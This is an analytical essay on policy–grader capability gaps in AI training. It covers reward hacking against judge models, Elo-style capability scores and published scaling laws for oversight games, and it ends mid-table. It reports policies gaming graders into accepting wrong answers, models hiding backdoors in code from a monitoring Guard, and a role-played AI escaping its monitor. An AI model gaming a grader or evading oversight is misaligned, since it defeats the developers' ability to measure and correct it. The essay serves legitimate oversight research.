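# Why a single capability score cannot define the gap between a policy and its grader

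## Policies, graders and what a gap score would have to do

Developers often train one AI model on scores that a second model gives to its answers. The model being trained is the policy, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. The grader produces the scores. It can be a program that runs tests, a reward model (a network that learned to score answers from examples), or a judge (an ordinary language model prompted for a verdict). Graders make mistakes, and a policy in training tends to move towards answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. Many researchers expect this to get worse as the policy becomes more capable than the grader, so they describe the danger by the difference between the two. For example, the grader might have a fifth of the policy's parameters, score ten points lower on a benchmark, or have a rating 400 points lower. This difference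 is the policy–grader gap. Expressing it as one number is convenient, but doing so relies on assumptions that few people state.

### A judge of school maths

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The judge was a frozen 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, Qwen2.5. It received the problem and the policy's worked solution, but no answer key, and answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with how strongly the judge favoured Yes. At each step the policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and the training algorithm reinforced those with above-average reward for their problem.

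One problem is to find the total number of pictures drawn when Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. At training step 57, the policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

The judge's score is the proxy reward, which training pushes up. The true reward is what the developers wanted, in this case a right answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a proxy as a simpler specification standing in for an objective that nobody can observe. Many of these experiments use school maths because, unusually, researchers can observe the objective there. They keep the answer key out of training and compare results against it.

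The grader's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In Wang's run, this rate was 0.22 before training and 0.54 over steps 101 to 150. The second figure is somewhat too high, because 12 of the 50 accepted "wrong" answers that Wang checked by hand were right answers that the automatic checker had misread. On 200 problems held back from training, the grader accepted 66% of the policy's answers at the start and 78% at step 150, while the policy's accuracy was 61% both times. The policy still had room to learn, since the same recipe with the answer key as the reward raised its accuracy by about five points.

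This judge did fairly well by the usual measure, AUC, which is the chance that a grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the judge's AUC was 0.87 on the policy's answers before training. But training changes the answers, and the judge may not tell right from wrong as well on the new ones.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the bookkeeping that connects these quantities:

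pass rate = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter model answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning and then judge its own answers. Before training, the model solved 20.9% of the problems, accepting about 96% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. The formula gives a pass rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or about 0.72, and nearly three quarters of the accepted answers were wrong. Training the model on its own verdicts raised the pass rate to 0.94 but left accuracy at 0.20. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, because only accepted wrong answers can push it above accuracy.

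Both experiments show reward hacking in the broad sense: the policy gets a higher score from the grader without doing better at the intended task. Some definitions are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the trained policy to end up with less true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, the run with the 7-billion-parameter judge doesn't count, because accuracy held steady, but Wang's run with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge does, because the same policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. The broad sense suits a discussion of gaps better, because a judge that passes half of all wrong answers has failed whether or not the policy also got worse at arithmetic.

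The oldest formal treatment suggests that looking at the grader alone is not enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in that set in opposite orders. The choice of set matters a great deal. Over all possible policies that act with some randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Practically every grader is therefore hackable by some policy. A gap score is supposed to measure how far a particular policy will get against a particular grader, which this result leaves open.

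### Why people want one number

The most common reason to want a gap score is to choose a grader. Training calls the grader on every answer, and a large judge costs more per call than a small one, so a developer would like to know how small a judge can be and still grade well enough. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When a company trains its next model, the best grader it already has may be the previous one. They also link reward hacking directly to the gap, writing that it "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

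Other people want a gap score to provide a safety margin. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. In the United States, the standard for aircraft is fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, and the standard for nuclear reactors is core damage less than once in 10,000 years. AI oversight has no comparable standard. If the size of the gap predicted the chance of failure, a regulator or a company could set a maximum gap.

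The most ambitious use of a gap score is forecasting. Developers can't test a grader against a policy that doesn't exist yet, but they might be able to predict the gap at which oversight breaks down from a curve fitted on today's pairs, provided that pairs of stronger models behave like pairs of weaker ones.

### How people measure the gap

Parameter counts are the crudest measure and the easiest to get. *FormalJudge* (2026) takes four models from one family, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and tries each one as judge of all four as agents, giving 16 combinations. Researchers usually quote the ratio of the two parameter counts. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the counts, so this gap is also one number minus another.

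Benchmark scores come closer to the task. To show that their judge was the weaker model, Kenton and colleagues had it solve the problems itself, and it got about 66% right. Their policy started slightly below that, overtook the judge early in training, and peaked near 73% when it trained on the judge's verdicts alone. The gap therefore changed sign during the run, and a score taken beforehand would soon have been out of date. Wang uses a subtler measure, which subtracts the policy's accuracy from the judge's AUC after a transformation that stretches differences near 0 and 1. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the result is 1.49 in the judge's favour. This is more informative than a parameter ratio, but it compares the judge's skill at grading with the policy's skill at solving, so the two are no longer measured on one scale.

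The remaining measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If a grader is rated 400 points below a policy, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the grader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or 9.1%. With a 200-point gap it would be 24%, and with an 800-point gap about 1%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the grader by ten. Adding the same amount to both ratings doesn't change the prediction, because the formula contains only their difference. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that it is the standard way to learn a reward from human preferences, and that it turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one of two outputs.

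Ratings are inferred by finding the numbers that best reproduce a record of wins and losses, so the 9.1% is a prediction about the kind of contest in that record. A general rating fitted to people's votes between chatbot answers predicts those votes. Using it to forecast oversight requires a further, substantial inference. At the same general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that a chain of overseers has a 9.4% to 51.7% chance of succeeding, depending on the game.

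### The strong claim

For a gap score to do all the work people want from it, something like this would have to be true:

exploitation = f(c(policy) − c(grader))

Here c assigns each model one number, and f converts the policy's score minus the grader's into an amount of exploitation, which rises as that difference grows. The same c must apply to every model, whether it is writing answers or grading them, and the same f must apply to every task, since the right-hand side doesn't include the task.

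Few people openly defend the claim when it is stated this baldly, but parts of it appear as working assumptions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a method in which two models settle their disagreements in front of a judge. To prove theorems about it, they give each model, including the judge, a single capability number and use the same increasing function to convert every number into an accuracy, so one c applies to all of them. Engels and colleagues are more careful and fit separate ratings for each game and each side.

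Exploitation, the left-hand side, also needs a careful definition. It could mean the false positive rate after a fixed amount of training, the number of steps before that rate rises sharply, or the excess of the pass rate over accuracy, and one can change without the others. When there is no answer key, researchers often add a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one from another model family, and warns that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either. Measuring exploitation this way already depends on ranking graders by strength.

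Three consequences follow from the formula, and each is open to test.

The formula predicts equal exploitation in any two policy-grader pairs with equal gaps, because f receives the same input and must return the same output, whichever models are involved. A safety margin depends on this. Wang built pairs to test it, and in the main comparison the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner. Equal gaps can also be obtained by letting a model grade itself, since its gap is then zero under any c. When Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model was trained this way, its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by 0.74 when it answered without reasoning, and by 0.09 when it reasoned first, on a related set of problems and with a single training run. Treating the model that couldn't reason as a weaker policy makes the formula fit worse, because it predicts less exploitation from a weaker policy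 and Zhou found far more.

Raising the policy's and the grader's scores equally should leave the risk unchanged. This is mathematically the same property as before, but it matters separately because forecasting relies on it. A developer who replaces both models with better ones and keeps the gap the same expects the old risk to carry over. Zhou's limit rules this out when exploitation is measured by how far the pass rate exceeds accuracy. If both models improve in step on a fixed set of problems until the policy solves 99% of them, the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 0.01, whatever the gap. A defender of the gap score can switch to the false positive rate, which has no such limit, or make the problems harder as the models improve. The second option depends entirely on f being the same for every task.

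If the gap is a difference in capability scores, graders should keep the same order against every policy. When grader A has a higher c than grader B, any policy leads A by less than it leads B, and so exploits A no more than B. Anyone who picks a grader from a leaderboard is relying on this. It is also the most robust consequence of the definition, and so the most damaging one to lose. Someone defending the score could stretch the scale of c until awkward pairs no longer had equal gaps, but no stretching can reverse the order of the graders. If A withstands one policy better than B does, and B withstands another better than A does, then no single ranking of graders is right, and every formula that gives each grader one strength score fails, including subtraction.

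### The weaker claim

A much more modest claim, that some general score correlates with exploitation across some collection of models, is often true. In *FormalJudge*, ordinary language-model judges detected deception less accurately as the agent got larger, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Kenton and colleagues saw faster hacking when they weakened their judge further.

Neither result does much to support the strong claim. With the policy held fixed, weakening the judge both widens the gap and makes the judge worse, so faster hacking could equally be explained by the judge alone. *FormalJudge* also tested a method in which the judge only extracts simple facts and a logic solver does the rest. This method's accuracy stayed above 90% for all agent sizes, with the same models and therefore the same parameter gaps. At the very least, f would need to take the grading procedure as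 an input.

Exploitation can even fall as capability rises. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding agents' results on visible tests overstate their results on hidden ones, and plots this against scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The overstatement was smaller for stronger models. The formula predicts the opposite, because the grader is a set of tests and a more capable policy therefore widens the gap. The paper attributes the result to stronger models being better at working out what the specification intends. General ability helps a policy both do the task and fake it, and a single c cannot separate these two effects.

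Even a correlation in the right direction may not be enough for choosing a grader. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies on judges' scores against written criteria, and a judge with 32 billion parameters gave results comparable to one with 235 billion. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a compact judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a better policy than a larger judge did. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained the same starting policies against two judges of 1.5 billion parameters each. On hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate judge (98% against 93%) in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The researchers had planted tricks in the policies beforehand, such as answering with a lone bracket, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary training. Even so, the parameter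 gap was the same for both judges, and choosing by accuracy would have picked the one that was exploited more. Exploitation depended on how often the policy tried a trick that the particular judge would accept.

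## How general capability is reduced to one number, and what the number leaves out

The strong claim requires a number c for every model. One score can summarise a great deal about a model, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks test quite different things. But a policy–grader gap is a difference between two such scores, and a difference can be much less reliable than the scores themselves.

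### The case for a single score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph on Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures, but Epoch AI also describes correlations across categories as nearly as high as those within them, so the within-category figure must be the higher one.) Someone who knows how models rank at maths can therefore predict their ranking at coding almost as well as their ranking on a second maths test.

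Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many scores, gives similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, and the largest component accounted for 79%. For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, Zhu also tried predicting the scores from the plain average of the other eleven benchmarks. That average explained 77% of the variance.

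A combined score can also predict measurements that didn't go into it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared their score with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The combined score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data to check.

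A common scale also lets us compare a policy and its grader when shared test results are missing or uninformative. A grader is often older than its policy, and the two may never have been evaluated on the same test. Even if they have, the test may be so easy that both score near 100%, or so hard that both score near zero.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale. They connect the two with this equation:

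expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. The same model should score 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

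Only the scores are known at the start. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of them, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on one scale. If an old model was tested on A and B, and a new one on B and C, their results on B help to show how much harder C is than A.

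As with Elo ratings, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each model, it publishes the average of a range of plausible values, with a 90% interval.

This is very close to an Elo rating in which models play against benchmarks, except that the slope varies by benchmark. In the Elo formula, a lead of a given size always multiplies the odds by the same amount. Here, a ten-point lead multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2, on WeirdML, and by e^2.1, or about 8, on ARC-AGI. The strong claim requires the same f for every task, but even the index built to express capability as one number has to use a different curve for each benchmark. A defender of the gap score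 could also estimate a slope for each grading task, but that would require data from the task, and much of the score's appeal was that it avoided this work.

Subtracting one score from another raises a further problem. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data can support an order of models but not the distances between them, which come from the assumed curve. With a slope of 1, the curve makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. Other curves can fit benchmark data about as well but space the models differently. Epoch AI does treat the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. According to the essay, changing the curve would mostly alter fine detail, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But that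 detail matters for gaps, because two models five points apart under one curve might be three or seven apart under another.

The mix of benchmarks also affects distances. If Epoch adds several hard coding tests, a model unusually good at coding moves up relative to the rest. The essay suggests that this may explain part of the apparent acceleration in ECI during 2024, when many new reasoning-heavy benchmarks arrived around the same time as reasoning models. It describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

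### Ratings made from votes

The best-known rating of chatbots comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the calculation in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote becomes a row of data with a 1 for the model shown on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths that best predict which answer won. According to LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, the operators normally multiply these strengths by 400 and add 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, which doesn't affect the predictions.

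Voters reward more than correctness. When Li and colleagues controlled for answer length and formatting in the regression, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. The correction is imperfect, because a longer answer can also be a better one, for example when it explains its reasoning. But part of the rating gap between two models can clearly come from how much they write.

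Developers can also aim for votes directly. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that the site's operators said was customised to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

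Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' larger estimates come from a simulation whose results they report inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's figure seems safer. Under its April 2026 rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows private variants but marks their scores as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release.

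A 17-point lead is small. By the Elo formula, it means winning 52.4% of votes instead of 50%. Differences this small matter when two models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, changed which model came first. In both votes, a much weaker model had beaten one of two nearly tied versions of GPT-4. Arena now publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

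### Claudiness

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also looked at what remains once general capability is taken out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance, less than the 75% and 79% above, perhaps because the dataset has many more benchmarks and Epoch had to estimate a lot of missing scores. The component's weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average. Among the twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the total weight, the weights range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

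The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced maths. The post calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

One borderline component would be weak evidence, but the same pattern appears elsewhere. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their single score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended the other way. They accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Epoch AI has since added separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with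 a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), also from Epoch AI, reports that most generations of Claude scored above their general index in software engineering and most scored below it in maths, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of it in maths. If a developer had used one of the earlier Claude models to grade an OpenAI model's maths, the gap between their general scores would probably have understated the policy's advantage at solving the problems.

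The post on Claudiness also offers two explanations for why one component is so large. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

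The difference matters a great deal for a policy in training. The correlations describe finished models that developers made to be good at many things, but a policy that gets thousands of steps of practice on one task against one grader is becoming a specialist. In the contingent world, its skill at that task can rise a long way while its general score hardly moves. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their domain.

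### Does the score measure what its name says?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after. Kearns (2025) applies this idea to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and finds that the dominant factor in one large set of scores appears to be largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative treats size as a separate input that affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores with some measurement error. This removes the dominant factor and predicts performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws do. Zhu reports that, in Kearns's work, removing what size predicts lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of shared ability remains, but some of what people call a capability gap is a difference in parameter count.

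Developers seldom publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half the variance in the main factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include no drop. The trend partly reflects real progress, but Epoch AI points out that it also raises the correlations between benchmarks. The models in one of its datasets run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models from the same release window, which excludes such easy comparisons.

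Zhu also found that the number of capabilities depends on the method used to count them. A rule fixed in advance supported a single factor, with no second factor for the benchmarks of paid work. Yet three factors predicted those benchmarks better than a plain average did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. The advantage held for the prediction methods that fitted best but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Four percentage points is a modest gain for someone choosing a model. However, none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests grading, so the 77% is not direct evidence of how well a general score predicts a grader's performance.

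### From good scores to bad gaps

A simple calculation shows how a score can describe models well and gaps badly. Suppose that

domain skill = general skill + residual

where the residual is how much better or worse a model is in one domain than its general skill suggests. Let the residuals be independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real models.

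If the policy leads the grader by 0.5 in general skill, its lead in a given domain is 0.5 plus the difference between the two residuals. The variances add, so that difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The order reverses whenever the difference is below −0.5, which is 0.35 standard deviations below average. This happens in about 36% of domains. The same calculation for other leads gives:

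| General lead | Domains where the order reverses | Range of leads in the middle 95% of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | −2.3 to 3.3 |
| 1 | 24% | −1.8 to 3.8 |
| 2 | 8% | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.2 to 5.8 |

The general score in this example summarizes the domains well. If general skill has a standard deviation of 2 across all models, it accounts for 80% of the variance in each domain, and any two domains correlate at 0.8, much like the real benchmarks above. For two models picked at random, the general score gives the right order in about 85% of domains, largely because most such pairs are far apart in general skill. When one model leads by only 0.5, the score gives the right order in 64% of domains, compared with 50% for random guessing.

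Real residuals aren't independent, as Claudiness shows. Two models from one developer probably share strengths and weaknesses, which makes reversals rarer. If their residuals correlate at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 reverses in 31% of domains instead of 36%. But the calculation treats solving and grading as the same skill. If grading is partly a separate skill, the grader has a further residual and reversals become more common.

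A single score is therefore most reliable when the gap is wide, and even then mainly for showing which model is stronger. With a general lead of 3, the lead in a particular domain could easily be 1 or 5, so the score is a poor basis for a safety margin that depends on the size of the gap. It is least reliable for models that are close in capability, as may well be the case when a developer uses its previous model to grade the next one. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks later, at 161.7, with 90% intervals that overlap by more than two points. If the older model had the five-point advantage in maths from Epoch's example and the newer one had none, the older model would be ahead in maths.

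## The 2025 scaling laws for oversight games

General scores work best for models that are far apart, and Engels and colleagues studied how likely a weaker model is to oversee a much stronger one successfully. Even so, they used ratings from oversight games rather than putting general ratings straight into the Elo formula. They had language models play games in which one player tries to defeat the other's supervision, rated the models on the results, and worked out how those ratings change as general ability rises.

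### Two ratings for every model

In each game, the overseer is called the Guard and the player trying to thwart it is called the Houdini. The Guard corresponds to the grader and the Houdini to the policy, though neither is trained during the games. Every model plays both roles. Entry P_ij of the results table is the share of games that Guard i wins against Houdini j, so a full table for 14 models has 196 entries.

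A fitting program then searches for the ratings that best reproduce the table. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the standard Elo formula converts the difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's rating into the Guard's chance of winning.

A model rated 1,100 as a Guard and 900 as a Houdini would win 76% of its games as Guard against a copy of itself, while a model rated 1,000 in both roles would win half. Under the strong claim, both models would have the same win rate, because a model's capability gap to its own copy is always zero.

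The fit replaces 196 win rates with 28 ratings, which works only if no Guard is unusually good or bad against particular Houdinis.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where voters partly reward length and formatting. Their models spanned only 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B at 1,103 to a version of GPT-4o at 1,377, and all of them are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

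### The double ReLU

A model's domain Elo is its rating in one game and one role. Engels and colleagues expect it to change with general Elo in three stages. Below some level of general Elo, g1, a model can't really play the game, and a little more general ability makes no difference. From g1 to g2, domain Elo rises linearly with general Elo. Above g2, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so more general ability doesn't help. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw.

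The formula for a model with general Elo g is:

domain Elo = E1 + α × [ReLU(g − g1) − ReLU(g − g2)]

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. E1 is the height of the lower plateau, and the slope α is the number of domain points gained for each general point. The first ReLU starts the rise at g1 and the second cancels it from g2 onwards, hence the name "double ReLU".

Suppose that E1 is 900, g1 is 1,150, g2 is 1,300 and α is 2. A model with a general rating of 1,100 is on the lower plateau, so its domain Elo is 900. A model at 1,200 is 50 points above g1, so its domain Elo is 900 + 2 × 50 = 1,000. At 1,350 the formula gives 900 + 2 × (200 − 50) = 1,200, and any stronger model also gets 1,200.

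Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the straight middle part is a simplification. They leave out a plateau where the data don't show one. They choose between the curves with the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. That is sensible with so few models, since a four-parameter curve can fit a lot of noise in 14 points.

They first tested the curve on a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding one, two, three or four to a count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can win, because the opponent can then reach only 17 to 20, all within four of 21. By the same reasoning, a player can force 16 from 11, 11 from 6, and 6 from 1. The first player can therefore always win by saying 1 and then adding 5 − k whenever the opponent adds k.

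Each model received the rules and wrote a program to play this game in its place, and the programs played each other. The models' game ratings followed the expected shape, with a flat stretch for weak models, a climb, and a second flat stretch for models whose programs had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suspect the arena ratings are the cause, since they may reflect voters' preferences more than a model's intelligence.

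Even in this toy game, the effect of a gap between two models' capability scores depends on where those scores fall. A 100-point gap could decide most games in the range where skill at the game rises with the score, but two models 100 points apart on the upper plateau play equally well.

### Four games

In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia, here the Houdini, and the other five are villagers, here the Guards. Each night the Mafia removes a player, and each day the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins once only one villager is left. Models' ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general Elo, but the rise was steeper for villagers, so more capable models gained more at detecting deception than at deceiving.

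In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the transcript and picks one. The judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges earned higher ratings, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat ratings because debate is adversarial. Presumably a stronger debater helps the true side as much as the false one. If so, the Houdini in this game is not simply trying to fool the judge, and we can infer little from its flat rating about a policy that is.

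A judge's slope can also disappear when only the questions change and the rules of the game stay the same. Two other question sets, one on long texts and one on formal logic, gave curves similar to those from TruthfulQA. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave mostly flat lines for both judges and debaters.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini wins by altering a program so that it still passes the original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the Houdini names, and gets past the Guard's inspection. The Houdini's rating rose steeply with general Elo, while the Guard's rose only slightly. The Guards started higher, and even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

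More capable Houdinis won more often because their programs met the two technical conditions more often. Among the programs that met both, those from more capable models were no more likely to deceive the Guard. The Houdini rating in this game therefore tracks programming ability. On this evidence, general ability didn't improve performance on the part of the task that resembles fooling a grader.

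Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. The Houdini plays an AI system that wins if it escapes, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates five rounds and then decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair played 50 games. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part, so it has no ratings for this game. Guard ratings rose with general Elo, while Houdini ratings stayed mostly flat. Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules so that more capable Houdinis would do better, but this had little effect. They suggest that the models may all have used similar strategies. The narrator could also be responsible, since one model decides every game and a strong plan helps only if that model recognises it as strong.

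### What the slopes do to a gap

These curves determine whether a general gap can predict anything. Take the straight parts of the Guard and Houdini lines, with slopes m_G and m_H. Let x be the Guard's general rating and d the general gap, so that the Houdini's general rating is x + d. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

Houdini's lead in the game = b + m_H × d + (m_H − m_G) × x

Here b is the difference between the two lines' starting heights. For a given game, the gap d determines the lead only if the lines have equal slopes, and the slopes did not look equal in any of the four games.

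In Debate, m_H is close to zero, so the gap d has almost no effect. The formula reduces to b − m_G × x, which depends on how good the judge is and hardly at all on how much better the debaters are. Wargames is similar. In Backdoor Code, m_G is close to zero, and the formula reduces to b + m_H × (x + d). This depends mostly on the Houdini's general rating, x + d, and little on the Guard's. Mafia is the only game where both ratings matter much, and even there they have different weights.

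A developer can't keep the risk constant by keeping the general capability gap constant. Suppose a game has a Guard slope of 1 and a Houdini slope of 0.5, and the two models are evenly matched. If both gain 200 general points, the Guard gains 200 points in the game and the Houdini gains 100, so the Guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. If the slopes were swapped, it would fall to 36%. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini slope is also steeper than the Guard slope, so equal general gains for both models would make oversight worse.

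Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight methods in which the Guard starts ahead and the line is steep for Guards and shallow for Houdinis. This is good advice, and it amounts to changing the task so that the capability gap matters less.

### Chains of overseers

If a Guard is too weak to oversee a target model, it might oversee a model of intermediate strength, which could then oversee the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. At each stage, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which becomes the trusted overseer for the next stage if the oversight succeeds.

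In their calculation, n stages divide the general gap into n equal parts. Set the first Guard's domain Elo to 0, and let D be the domain Elo of the final Houdini, so that D is also the Houdini's lead over that Guard. With d again as the general gap, and stages numbered from j = 0 to n − 1, the ratings are:

Guard at stage j = j × m_G × d / n

Houdini at stage j = D − m_H × d + (j + 1) × m_H × d / n

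At the last stage, j + 1 equals n, so the last two terms of the Houdini's rating cancel and the rating is D, as it should be. The Elo formula turns each pair of ratings into a chance that the Guard wins. Since the Guard must win at every stage, the chance of overall success is the product of these chances. Adding a stage makes each contest easier but adds one more to win. Engels and colleagues try different values of n and keep the one with the highest product.

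The simplest case has both slopes equal to 1. Each stage then has the same chance of success, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((D − d + d/n) / 400))^(−n)

The quantity d − D is the Guard's advantage, meaning how far a model's rating as Guard exceeds its rating as Houdini. For a general gap of 400, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Stages | No advantage | Advantage of 200 | Advantage of 400 | Advantage of 800 |
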